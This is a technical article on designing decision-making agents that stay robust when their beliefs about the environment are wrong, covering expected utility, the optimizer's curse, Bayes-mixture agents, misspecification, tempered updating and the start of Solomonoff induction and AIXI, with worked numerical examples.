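# Designing agents that perform well in an unknown environment

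## How an agent's expected utility comes apart from what it gets

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives their results: an investor, a chess program, a robot in a warehouse. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose. The agent assigns a probability to each relevant state of the world and a utility to each possible outcome, which is a number measuring how much the agent wants that outcome. It then takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma gives the example of a person deciding whether to live on a boat for a year. The year is worth 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not, while staying at home is worth 100 either way. Someone who thinks the chances are even should go, because the expected utility of the year afloat is 0.5 × 200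 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which is more than 100.

The figure of 110 depends on the sailor's belief that the boat is as likely to leak as not. If it does leak, the year brings 20, whereas staying home would have brought 100. An agent that maximises expected utility does so under its own beliefs, and the calculation includes no check of those beliefs against the world. Statisticians, economists, control engineers and AI researchers have all worked on how to build an agent that does well even if it starts out ignorant or mistaken about its environment. Some of their designs average over many candidate environments. Others explore, defer to a mentor, prepare for the worst case or try to keep regret small. The designs share a formal vocabulary, and many of the disputes depend on it.

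### The same sum under two probability laws

At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation, often with a numerical reward. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that chooses the next action based on the history, possibly at random. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given the history and the action just taken. This definition is broad enough that the reward at step one thousand can depend on the action at step one. The agent's *prior* is the set of weights it gives to the candidate environments before the first step.

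*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives a current version of this setting, with finitely many actions and observations and rewards between 0 and 1. It defines the *value* of a policy in an environment as the average total of future rewards the policy collects there, with each later step counting for less by a constant factor. Utility is more general, because the designer can assign it to a whole history in any way, including as a discounted sum of rewards.

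Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, show where belief enters. Take a history $h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_T o_T$ of actions and observations. Its probability is a product of two factors, one from each side of the interaction. Write $\pi(h)$ for the probability that the policy supplies those actions when it sees those observations, and $Q(h)$ for the probability that the actual environment supplies those observations in response to those actions. The agent does not know $Q$. It has a predictive model $P$ in its place. So there are two sums:

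$$\text{subjective expected utility} = \sum_h \pi(h)\,P(h)\,U(h)$$

$$\text{true expected utility} = \sum_h \pi(h)\,Q(h)\,U(h)$$

Subjective expected utility is what the agent expects the policy to earn. True expected utility is what the same policy earns on average in the environment the agent is actually in. The histories, the utilities and the policy are the same in both sums, and the whole difference comes from having $P$ in one and $Q$ in the other:

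$$\sum_h \pi(h)\,[P(h) - Q(h)]\,U(h)$$

Because $\pi(h)$ multiplies every term, a mistake about histories that the policy never reaches adds nothing to this difference. Such a mistake can still do harm, since the agent uses the same model to decide which policies to reject. If all the utilities lie within a range of width $R$, this difference is at most $R$ times the total variation distance between the two laws, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of histories. If the utilities are unbounded, the difference can be arbitrarily large.

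Learning does not remove the underlying problem. A policy already specifies how the agent will respond to whatever it observes, so choosing a policy means choosing a way of learning, and the agent makes that choice using only its prior. Ortega and Braun call a policy chosen this way "a very risky bet", because the designer commits a lot of resources before having any evidence that the model or the prior is adequate.

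### Three actions and three environments

In a small example, an agent acts once and can act boldly, hedge, or play steady. It is in one of three environments, A, B or C, to which it assigns probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Action | A (belief 0.8) | B (belief 0.15) | C (belief 0.05) | Subjective expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bold | 100 | 50 | 0 | 87.5 |
| hedged | 75 | 60 | 20 | 70 |
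| steady | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The maximiser picks bold by a wide margin. If B stays three times as likely as C, the agent's belief in A would have to fall from 0.8 to one third before hedged matched bold's expected utility. The agent expects 87.5 from bold, but it gets 100 if the environment is A and nothing if it is C.

In C, the agent has both overestimation and regret. *Overestimation* is the utility the agent expects minus what it gets, here 87.5 − 0 = 87.5. *Regret* is the best utility achievable in the actual environment minus what the agent gets there, here 40 − 0 = 40, because steady would have yielded 40. Either can be zero when the other is not. An agent that plays steady in A expects 40 and gets 40, so its overestimation is zero, but its regret is 60. An agent that plays hedged in B expects 70 and gets 60, so it overestimates by 10, but its regret is zero because 60 is the most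 achievable there. A designer who cared only about overestimation could always choose steady, and the agent would predict its utility accurately but perform poorly.

Overestimation can be negative, as it is for bold in A, but regret against the best achievable utility is always at least zero. Some authors measure regret against another benchmark, such as the best policy in a restricted set or a human expert's performance, and an agent that beats that benchmark has negative regret.

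The literature on randomised experiments makes nearly the same distinction. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes two errors that an experimenter makes by picking the treatment with the best estimated result and taking that estimate at face value. The first, overestimation, is the estimate minus the chosen treatment's true mean. The second is the estimate minus the best treatment's true mean. Regret is the first error minus the second. For bold in C, the overestimation is 87.5, and the expected 87.5 exceeds the best achievable 40 by 47.5, so the regret is 87.5 − 47.5 = 40.

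Suppose the entry for bold in C were −340. The subjective expected utility of bold would drop to 70.5, still above the 70 for hedged, so the agent would act boldly and lose 340 in C. If the entry were below −350, the agent would switch to hedged. The weight of 0.05 on C therefore gives some protection, in proportion to its size. Now suppose the agent gives A probability 0.85, B probability 0.15, and C no weight. The subjective expected utility of bold is then 92.5 whatever the entry for C, so the agent would act boldly even if that entry were minus a million. As the entry falls, both overestimation and regret in C grow without limit.

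*Realizability*, the assumption that the actual environment is among the agent's hypotheses with positive weight, rules out this second agent. When it holds, many authors say that the agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth*. *Misspecification* is the failure of realizability, meaning that none of the agent's hypotheses is true. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), which models AI systems as agents with faulty world models, uses a slightly narrower definition, on which a class of models is misspecified only if the truth lies outside its closure, so that the models cannot approximate the truth arbitrarily closely. The two definitions differ in unusual cases. For example, if an agent's hypotheses about a coin cover every rational bias but the true bias is irrational, the agent is misspecified under the first definition but not the second, because none of its hypotheses is true but some are arbitrarily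 close to the truth.

Misspecification, such as a missing column in a decision table, is probably normal for real agents. Thoma describes how Savage, whose 1954 theory is the usual foundation for this subject, wanted the states in the table to include everything that might matter to the agent. Nobody can write down such a table, so actual agents use a coarser one, which Savage called a "small world", and hope that the full table would give the same answer.

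Realizability also does not guarantee that an agent does well in the environment it is in. It holds in the original example, where C has a weight of 0.05, but the bold agent still gets nothing in C because it acts only once and has no chance to learn. Bold is the best action on average under the weights 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and "optimal" can mean no more than that for an agent of this kind. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same point about AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers every computable environment: no other agent has a higher expected reward under that prior, but AIXI does not necessarily get the highest reward in every environment.

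### Why choosing the maximum makes the error worse

Errors of belief don't average out over many decisions, because choosing the option with the highest estimated value favors options whose value was overestimated. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a decision maker who always chooses this way should expect disappointment even if each estimate is unbiased.

Their illustration has three options, all worth 0. The analyst's estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, so each is as likely to be too high as too low. The option that looks best is the one with the highest error, and its estimated value averages 0.85. That average rises to about 1.54 with ten options and about 2.04 with thirty. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for the size of the effect, which is the standard deviation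 of the error times a factor that grows with the number of options. Searching through more options therefore increases the overestimate, though slowly.

The general argument takes two steps. Let option $i$ have true value $\mu_i$ and estimate $V_i$, with $V_i$ equal to $\mu_i$ on average. The average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages, a case of Jensen's inequality, so the winning estimate is on average at least as high as the best true value. And the best true value is at least as high as the true value of whatever the agent picked:

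$$\mathbb{E}[\max_i V_i] \;\ge\; \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\mu_{\text{chosen}}]$$

The difference between the first and last terms of the inequality is the average overestimation, and the difference between the last two terms is the average regret. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses the same inequality to derive the bias for decisions fitted to data. It connects this bias with overfitting, where a statistical model appears to perform better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

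When all ten options are truly worth 0, no choice is better than any other, so regret is zero and the whole 1.54 is overestimation. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the decisions may be perfectly good and that the fault lies in the forecast of how well they will turn out. That is right for options whose estimates are equally noisy. The overestimation shrinks when the real differences between options are large compared with the noise. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulation, show this for three options with evenly spaced true values. With a spacing of one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54. With a spacing of three, the figures are 98% and 0.07.

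The optimizer's curse does more damage when some estimates are much noisier than others, because a maximising agent then tends to choose the options it understands least. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary of Smith and Winkler's work, gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, and the label is almost exact. Nine others each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. An agent that takes the box labelled 60 gets 15 coins fewer than it expected and about 5 fewer than the box labelled 50 would have given it, so the curse produces regret as well as an overestimate.

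Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction tends to be the one who has most overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* collects some of the evidence. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. This gap is suggestive at most, because a high bidder may know something its rivals do not. Classroom auctions provide cleaner evidence. Students bid for a jar worth $8.00, and the average winning bid was $10.01.

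Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior over the true values, treats each estimate as a noisy measurement, and ranks the options by their average true value given the estimates. If true values vary across options with a standard deviation of 1 and the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the right correction is to halve every estimate. The highest of ten estimates is about 2.18 on average, and halving it gives 1.09, which matches that option's average true value.

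The corrected figure remains unbiased after the agent selects an option, but the raw estimate does not. The raw estimate is unbiased for a fixed true value, averaged over the errors that might have occurred. When the agent chooses, however, it knows the estimates but not the true values. The corrected figure, a Bayesian average, is correct given those estimates. Because the choice depends only on the estimates, learning which option was chosen adds no information that the average has not already taken into account.

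The same holds in the payoff table. Bold's overestimation is −12.5 in A, 37.5 in B and 87.5 in C, which averages to zero with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. A Bayesian with a correct prior is not disappointed on average over the environments that the prior describes, but it may be badly disappointed in any one of them.

This correction depends on the prior being correct. Another commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that the adjusted values are just new estimates with the same problem, and the complaint has some merit. If the analyst in the example wrongly thinks that true values vary with a standard deviation of 2, the correction will appear to be multiplying by 0.8. The winner of the ten then looks worth 1.74 but is still worth 1.09, a disappointment of about 0.65. If the prior overrates some options more than others, maximising will favour those options, just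 as it favoured the noisy boxes.

### The case for maximising expected utility anyway

Despite these problems, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, call expected utility the de facto theory of rationality in AI. They also list two open problems with it: uncertainty about the model, and calculations that are usually intractable. Expected utility has this standing partly because the alternatives have their own problems, and partly because two arguments support it.

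*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) summarises Savage's theorem that a decision maker's preferences among actions satisfy certain reasonable-looking conditions if and only if there is a unique probability distribution, and a utility function unique up to its zero point and unit, such that the decision maker always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. Someone whose preferences meet these conditions is therefore maximising expected utility, even if they never calculate it. Daniel Ellsberg challenged the conditions in 1961, arguing that in some situations even a fully rational person should not act on any single probability distribution.

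The other argument appeals to exploitation. An agent that prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c* will pay a little each time to swap *a* for *b*, *b* for *c*, and *c* for *a*, and will end up with what it started with and less money. Philosophers have constructed similar sure-loss schemes for violations of most of the conditions behind expected utility. The exception is continuity, which requires that a small enough risk of something bad not outweigh a definite gain. An agent that violates continuity may pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily tiny risk, which looks strange but does not guarantee a loss.

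Both arguments concern whether an agent's beliefs and preferences are coherent, not whether its beliefs are true. An agent that is certain it is in environment A satisfies Savage's conditions, and no series of trades will pump money out of it merely because A is false. If it is actually in C, it acts boldly and gets 0. So even if both arguments are sound, maximizing expected utility doesn't protect an agent against the gaps described above.

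### Whether there is a true expected utility to miss

A strict Bayesian will object that there is no "true expected utility" for the agent's expectation to differ from. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, wrote in the preface to his 1974 treatise that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)* reproduces the passage, in which he groups objective probability with phlogiston, fairies and witches. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”*, points out that readers often take this as a denial of probability altogether, when de Finetti was only denying that it is a property of the world. But if probabilities are only ever somebody's opinions, the law $Q$ in the second sum refers to nothing, and we are left with only what the agent expects and what happens.

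The objection also matters in practice. An agent might assign A a probability of 0.8 and then ask whether 0.8 is right. If it has another number in mind, it should use that one, and if it doesn't, it is hard to see what it is asking.

Part of the reply is that the comparison doesn't require objective chances. Once the environment is fixed, nothing in the payoff table is left to chance. Bold has a payoff of 0 in C, so its "true expected utility" there is also 0. A follower of de Finetti can accept all nine numbers. Where an environment does involve chance, the true expected utility is what the policy would earn on average if observations came from a specified rule. A programmer can estimate that by running the policy in a simulator many times, without holding any view on whether the real world contains objective chances.

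The reply also depends on who is asking. The agent may be unable to step outside its own beliefs, but the designer need not share them. Ortega and Braun stress that the designer picks both the policy and the predictive model, and designers pick models for many reasons, including ease of computation. A designer can reasonably think that the agent's prior is poor and ask how the agent will do in environments the prior neglects. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* offers another meaning of "true" that even a strict Bayesian can use: the expected value one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. This meaning captures the error of a hasty analysis but not the error of a careful analysis from a bad prior, so it is narrower than the one in the second sum.

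The objection still has some force at the next step, when the designer knows how each policy does in each environment and has to choose a policy. A strict Bayesian would tell the designer to average each policy's results, weighting the environments by the designer's own probabilities. This is expected utility again, but with the designer's beliefs instead of the agent's. It is good advice for a designer who has such probabilities. It also allows for agents that follow some other rule because, as Thoma notes, a theory can be right about which choices are rational and still be a bad procedure to follow. But many designers will have no idea how likely environment C is, and the choice depends on it. If A and B keep their relative odds, the bold policy has the highest average when C has a weight of 0.05, the hedged policy is narrowly best at 0.5, and the steady policy is best at 0.7.

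## Averaging over a list of possible environments

A designer who doesn't know how likely an environment is can still put it on a list of candidates, give it some weight, and let the agent's experience adjust that weight. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (Hutter, 2002) analyses an agent built this way from any finite or countable list. The agent takes a weighted average of the listed environments, called the *mixture*, and plans as if the mixture were its actual environment. Hutter assumes throughout that the actual environment is on the list, an assumption called realizability.

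### The mixture, the update and the policy

Call the listed environments $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$ and their weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$, all positive and adding up to 1. The mixture gives a history $h$ the probability

$$P(h) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i(h)$$

and this $P$ serves as the agent's predictive model. Ortega and Braun call it a "super-environment", because the agent can plan in it exactly as it would in a single environment whose rules it knew. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the listed environments. If A, B and C each have a weight of one third, bold is worth (100 + 50 + 0)/3 = 50, hedged is worth 51.7 and steady is worth 40. The agent therefore hedges, though with the original weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 it acted boldly.

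As evidence comes in, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

$$w_i(h) = \frac{w_i\,Q_i(h)}{P(h)}$$

If one environment gave the observations twice the probability that another did, its weight doubles relative to the other's. The update takes little computation. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) reports that each step takes time proportional to the number of environments on the list.

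Suppose the agent plays the three-action game repeatedly in the same environment and sees its payoff after each round. Hedged yields 75 in A, 60 in B and 20 in C, so playing it once reveals the environment, and the agent plays the best action from the second round on. Its total regret is 25 in A, 0 in B and 20 in C, however long the game lasts.

The agent needs no separate rule for learning, because a policy's expected utility in the mixture already includes anything the agent might gain from what it learns. The best policy for a mixture can react differently to the same observation at different times. Hutter shows this for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next observation depends only on the last observation and the latest action. A mixture of several such environments lacks that property, because earlier observations give evidence about which one the agent is in.

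Finding the policy takes the most computation. An exhaustive search considers every sequence of actions and observations up to the horizon. With three actions, ten possible observations and a horizon of ten steps, there are 30¹⁰ sequences, or about 600 trillion.

*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) gives a reason for averaging. Its agent must accept or reject every possible *contract*, a list of gains and losses that depend on what happens. The agent accepts any sum or positive multiple of contracts it accepts, accepts any contract that cannot lose, and rejects any that is certain to lose. The paper's theorem is that such an agent must choose as if it had probabilities for what will happen. A policy is a kind of contract, because it yields a certain amount in each environment, so the agent must rank policies by some weighted average over environments. The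 theorem does not determine the weights, and with infinitely many environments it needs a further condition, which stops the agent from caring only about environments arbitrarily far down the list.

It also leaves open what to average. Sunehag and Hutter discuss an agent that divides its reward in each environment by the best achievable there, then averages these fractions. With equal weights, hedged scores 0.75, steady 0.69 and bold 0.61, so the agent still hedges, but steady now ranks above bold.

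### How wrong the predictions can be

Everything proved about the agent's predictions starts from one inequality. The mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, and one of them belongs to the actual environment. Write $Q$ for that environment and $w$ for its weight. Then for every history

$$P(h) \ge w\,Q(h)$$

This property is called *dominance*. The mixture may assign a lower probability to what actually happens than the true environment does, but never lower by more than a factor of $1/w$, even over a million steps.

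Taking logarithms, $\ln\,[Q(h)/P(h)]$ is at most $\ln(1/w)$. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per step. On average over what the actual environment produces, each term is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the true probabilities for the next observation and the agent's. A standard inequality makes that divergence at least as large as the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities. Adding up the steps gives

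$$\text{expected total squared prediction error} \;\le\; \ln\frac{1}{w}$$

For a weight of 1/1000, the bound is about 6.9, whatever the agent does and however long it runs. If each observation is a yes or no, a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so on average the agent can be that far off on at most about 345 steps. Halving the weight adds only 0.69 to the bound, so a designer can put many environments on the list without making the predictions much worse.

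### How much reward the agent can lose

The bound on regret is weaker. Since the best achievable utility in each environment is a fixed number, the policy with the highest average utility is also the one with the lowest average regret, using the same weights. Write $R_i(\pi)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in environment $i$, and $\pi^*$ for the agent's policy. For any other policy $\pi$ and any listed environment $j$,

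$$w_j R_j(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i R_i(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_i w_i R_i(\pi)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because regret against the best achievable utility is never negative. Dividing by $w_j$ shows that the agent's regret in any one environment is at most its average regret divided by that environment's weight. For example, hedged has regrets of 25, 0 and 20 in the three environments. With equal weights, its average regret is 15, so the bound in each environment is 15/(1/3) = 45.

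This bound also explains what happened as bold's payoff in C got worse. Under the original weights, hedged has an average regret of 0.8 × 25 + 0.05 × 20 = 21, so the agent's regret in C cannot exceed 21/0.05 = 420, however low bold's payoff there is. The most it can reach is 390, just before the agent switches to hedged. As the weight on C goes to zero, the bound goes to infinity, and at zero there is no bound.

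A small weight loosens the bound far more here than in prediction. Lowering the weight from 1/2 to 1/1000 raises the prediction bound from 0.7 to 6.9, but it multiplies the regret bound by 500 for the same average regret. Unlike a forecaster, which can recover from early mistakes, an agent may have to risk everything on one action before it has learned anything.

Hutter also proves that the agent's policy is *Pareto optimal*, which means no other policy does at least as well in every listed environment and strictly better in one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average, so the agent would have chosen it. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement. All three actions in the three-action game meet it, because each is the best one in some environment. In Hutter's stronger version, switching from the agent's policy to any other can bring gains in some environments, but the weighted losses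 in the others are at least as large as the weighted gains. With equal weights, switching from hedged to bold gains 25 in A but loses 10 in B and 20 in C.

Hutter calls a policy *self-optimizing* if, as the number of steps grows, its average reward per step approaches the best possible average in every environment on the list. The main result of Hutter's paper is that if any policy is self-optimizing for the list, the mixture agent is too. The proof divides the regret bound by the number of steps. The self-optimizing policy's regret per step goes to zero in every environment, so the weighted average of that regret also goes to zero, and dividing by a fixed weight doesn't change that. Sunehag and Hutter prove the corresponding result for the fraction of achievable reward, under the same condition.

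Hutter's example of a list that meets the condition is any countable set of Markov decision processes in which some policy visits every state again and again. The successful policy acts at random for roughly $m^{2/3}$ of its $m$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from what it saw, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by an amount that shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$. A mixture agent with a finite list does at least as well up to a constant factor, without being programmed to begin with random actions.

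Many lists fail the condition. For example, one of two doors might lead to permanent reward and the other to no reward ever. If the list contains both arrangements, no policy succeeds in both. The theorem then doesn't apply to any environment on the list, including those without such traps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still defines its Bayesian agent as described here and credits Hutter with both results, so these remain the standard guarantees.

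### The agent learns the value of what it does

The bound on prediction error holds for the actions that the agent takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends this result to utility. Under realizability, the difference between the value that the mixture assigns to the agent's policy and the policy's value in the actual environment converges to zero with probability one. By dominance, the mixture gives nonzero probability to anything that can happen in the actual environment, so its predictions about the whole future come to agree with the actual environment's probabilities. If rewards are bounded, the values come to agree too. The overestimation described earlier therefore vanishes in the long run.

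This kind of convergence, called *on-policy*, does not guarantee low regret. *Exploration Potential* (2016) explains that it does not require the agent's model to approach the truth, or the agent to learn what any other policy is worth. In an extreme case from the three-action game, Steady gives the same reward in all three environments, so an agent that keeps playing it learns nothing and its weights never change. If the agent is in A, it forgoes a reward of 60 every round.

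A far-sighted agent would often accept a loss to run a test, but only when the test looks worthwhile under its own weights. Suppose it gives C a weight of 0.99, splits the rest between A and B in their original proportions, and values each round at 0.95 times the one before. One round of hedged would reveal the environment at an expected loss of about 19.5. The knowledge would be worth about 0.54 per later round on average, or 10.2 over the discounted future. Given its weights and discounting, the agent is therefore right never to test. Realizability holds, since A has a weight of about 0.008, but the agent still plays steady forever.

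This does not contradict the self-optimizing theorem, because Hutter's version for discounted rewards requires the agent to look further and further ahead as it gets older. Formally, the ratio between the discount weights of successive steps must approach 1. Discounting by a constant factor fails this requirement, while giving step $k$ a weight of $1/k^2$ meets it. With those weights, the agent in the example would try hedged after about seventy rounds.

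### When no hypothesis on the list is true

All of these guarantees assume realizability. A slot machine with two arms shows what can happen without it. The safe arm always pays 0.6. The risky arm pays 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing, so it is the worse choice. The agent has two hypotheses about the risky arm. It gives weight 0.4 to a payout probability of 0.05 and weight 0.6 to a payout probability of 0.8.

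Before the first pull, the agent's forecast is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is exactly right. An agent that cared only about the next reward would correctly take the safe arm. A patient agent starts pulling the risky arm because a machine that pays 0.8 would be worth finding.

Each win multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and each loss multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Half the pulls win, so the logarithm of the odds grows on average by

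$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.05} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.2}{0.95} \approx 0.61$$

per pull, in units of natural logarithms (*nats*). After ten wins and ten losses, the odds on 0.8 are about 280,000 to 1. From then on the agent expects 0.8 from each pull and gets 0.5, while the safe arm offers 0.6. Over a thousand pulls it overestimates its total reward by about 300 and has a regret of about 100, and both keep growing in proportion to the number of pulls. The agent began with the right forecast, and learning took it away.

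The record of pulls is inconsistent with the agent's belief. A machine that pays with probability 0.8 should pay out on 8,000 of 10,000 pulls, give or take about 40, and this one pays out on about 5,000. But Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, and 0.05 fits the record even worse. The posterior converges on 0.8 whenever the true rate is above about 0.36, but the risky arm is worth pulling only if the true rate is above 0.6. If the true rate is between 0.36 and 0.6, more evidence makes the agent more confident in the wrong arm.

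Veness and colleagues prove a version of the prediction bound that covers this case. For any hypothesis on the list, the total squared error is at most the logarithm of one over its weight plus the KL divergence of the actual environment from that hypothesis. If some hypothesis is true, its divergence is zero and the result reduces to the earlier bound. If the divergence grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average error per step still goes to zero. Here the nearest hypothesis is 0.8, and its divergence grows by 0.22 nats with every pull, so the bound grows without limit. Once the agent has settled on 0.8, the actual squared error is 0.18 per pull.

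Economists call the state in which such an agent settles a *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes it as a state in which the agent believes only the hypotheses that best fit the data its own behaviour generates, and behaves optimally given those beliefs. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that such equilibria exist. *Epistemic Traps* applies the same loop to AI systems, whose policy affects the data they see, which shapes their beliefs and in turn their policy.

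The slot machine has two such resting points. In one, the agent pulls the risky arm and believes it pays 0.8 but earns 0.5. In the other, it pulls the safe arm, earns 0.6, and collects no data that could change its low estimate of the risky arm. Chance determines which one the agent reaches, since a run of early losses can send even a patient agent to the safe arm for good, where it ends up better off.

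A posterior can also become confident when the evidence favours neither hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) consider a fair coin and an observer whose two hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. Although both are equally wrong, after any given number of tosses $n$ there is a chance of at least 0.32 that the weight of one has fallen to about $2^{-\sqrt{n}/2}$, and a random walk determines which one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reasonably states that misspecification can lead to confidently wrong posteriors and unbounded regret.

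### Learning more slowly

One remedy keeps Bayes' rule but weakens the evidence. *Tempered* updating raises each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power $\eta$, the *learning rate*, before multiplying by its weight:

$$w_i(h) \;\propto\; w_i\,Q_i(h)^{\eta}$$

Setting $\eta$ to 1 gives the ordinary update, and setting it to 0 means that the agent never learns anything.

Grünwald and van Ommen give an example where this helps. In their simplest experiment, a fair coin flip determines the kind of each data point. On heads, $x$ is a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The statistician fits polynomials of degree up to 50 and wrongly assumes that the noise is the same everywhere. The right answer, a flat line at zero, is among the hypotheses and has substantial weight, but after 100 data points ordinary Bayesian averaging still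 favors wiggly, high-degree curves. In the main experiments, which use several independent inputs instead of powers of a single input, the squared error of Bayesian averaging stays at about three times the optimum until roughly 100 data points.

This happens because an average of many bad curves can give the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does. The averaged forecast is very confident near $x = 0$, where half the data lie exactly on the line. Bayes' rule therefore gives these curves more weight, even though they predict $y$ badly.

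Their *SafeBayes* algorithm chooses the learning rate $\eta$ by trying a range of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and predicts every point from those before it. It scores each prediction by the average loss of a single hypothesis drawn from the tempered posterior, so bad hypotheses don't score well just because their average predicts well. It then picks the $\eta$ with the lowest total loss. In the polynomial example, this value is about 0.4, and the wiggles largely disappear. Learning $\eta$ by Bayesian means is the more obvious approach, but it fails because it uses the same score that caused the problem and picks values close to 1. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did hardly any worse than the ordinary update and sometimes did better.

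These experiments involve fitting curves to data that arrive regardless of what the statistician does, which is easier than choosing actions. Tempering also doesn't help in the slot machine example. With a learning rate of 0.4, the log odds on 0.8 grow by 0.24 nats per pull instead of 0.61, so the agent reaches the same false belief a little later. Slower learning helps when a good hypothesis is on the list but the posterior does not readily concentrate on it.

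Later work has found further limits to the benefit. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that once there are enough data for the posterior to concentrate, the learning rate barely affects predictions. This is compatible with the polynomial example, where the posterior had not yet concentrated, but it makes the rate hard to choose. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) reports that existing methods for choosing it reflect different goals, and that predictive performance cannot guide the choice in large samples. Zafar and Nicholls had proposed choosing the rate with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. According to *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026), that check cannot distinguish between learning rates in the standard Gaussian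 linear model at any sample size.

### Making the list longer

In the slot machine example, the agent needs a better hypothesis. If the designer adds 0.5 to the list with a weight of only 1/1000, the new hypothesis gains 0.22 nats per pull on 0.8 and overtakes it after about thirty pulls. The agent then expects 0.5 from the risky arm and moves to the safe one. An approximately correct hypothesis can be enough. With hypotheses at every multiple of 0.1 and a true rate of 0.53, the agent settles on 0.5, which is close enough for it to choose the correct arm.

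When only one probability is unknown, the designer can include its whole range in the list. Grünwald and van Ommen note that their fair-coin problem disappears when the hypotheses cover every value from 0.2 to 0.8. For richer models, they conclude that an agent can learn as fast as with a correct model only if the list also contains every average of its members, so that no average does better than all of them. In ordinary regression, this would mean allowing the noise to be any blend of arbitrarily many bell curves, which they call clearly impractical.

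A longer list also gives each environment less weight. Doubling an equally weighted list adds 0.69 to the bound on prediction error and, for the same average regret, doubles the bound on regret in each environment. Adding even one environment can stop the self-optimizing theorem from applying to the whole list, if no policy can succeed both in the new environment and in the old ones. Still, a designer who worries about omitting the true environment has a reason to keep adding environments until the list contains every one that a computer program could simulate.

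## Averaging over every computable environment

Computer programs can simulate infinitely many environments, so an average over them cannot give each one the same weight. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, working on the simpler problem of predicting a sequence, proposed giving shorter programs more weight. Marcus Hutter extended the idea to agents in 2000 and called the result AIXI. AIXI assumes only that the actual environment is computable. Solomonoff's method has strong guarantees for prediction, but AIXI's guarantees for action have turned out to be very weak.

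### Weighting programs by their length

The definitions start from a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program written as a string of zeros and ones. The *Kolmogorov complexity* $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the list of results can print them. The complexity $K(Q)$ of an environment $Q$ is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

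*Solomonoff induction* gives a program $p$ of $\ell(p)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin for each bit. The predicted probability that a sequence begins with $x$ is the total weight of the programs whose output on the machine $U$ begins that way:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101010101. A 20-bit program alternates forever, and a 30-bit program alternates for ten digits and then prints only ones. Both fit the data, but the shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so it affects the prediction of the next digit far more. If that digit is 1, the shorter program no longer fits the data and is excluded.

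*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an equivalent construction that is closer in form to the mixtures above. Each environment $Q$ gets the weight $2^{-K(Q)}$, and the resulting probabilities match the coin-flip version's up to a constant factor. A prior of this kind is called a *universal prior*. The paper's formal definition is looser and requires only that every computable environment have positive weight.

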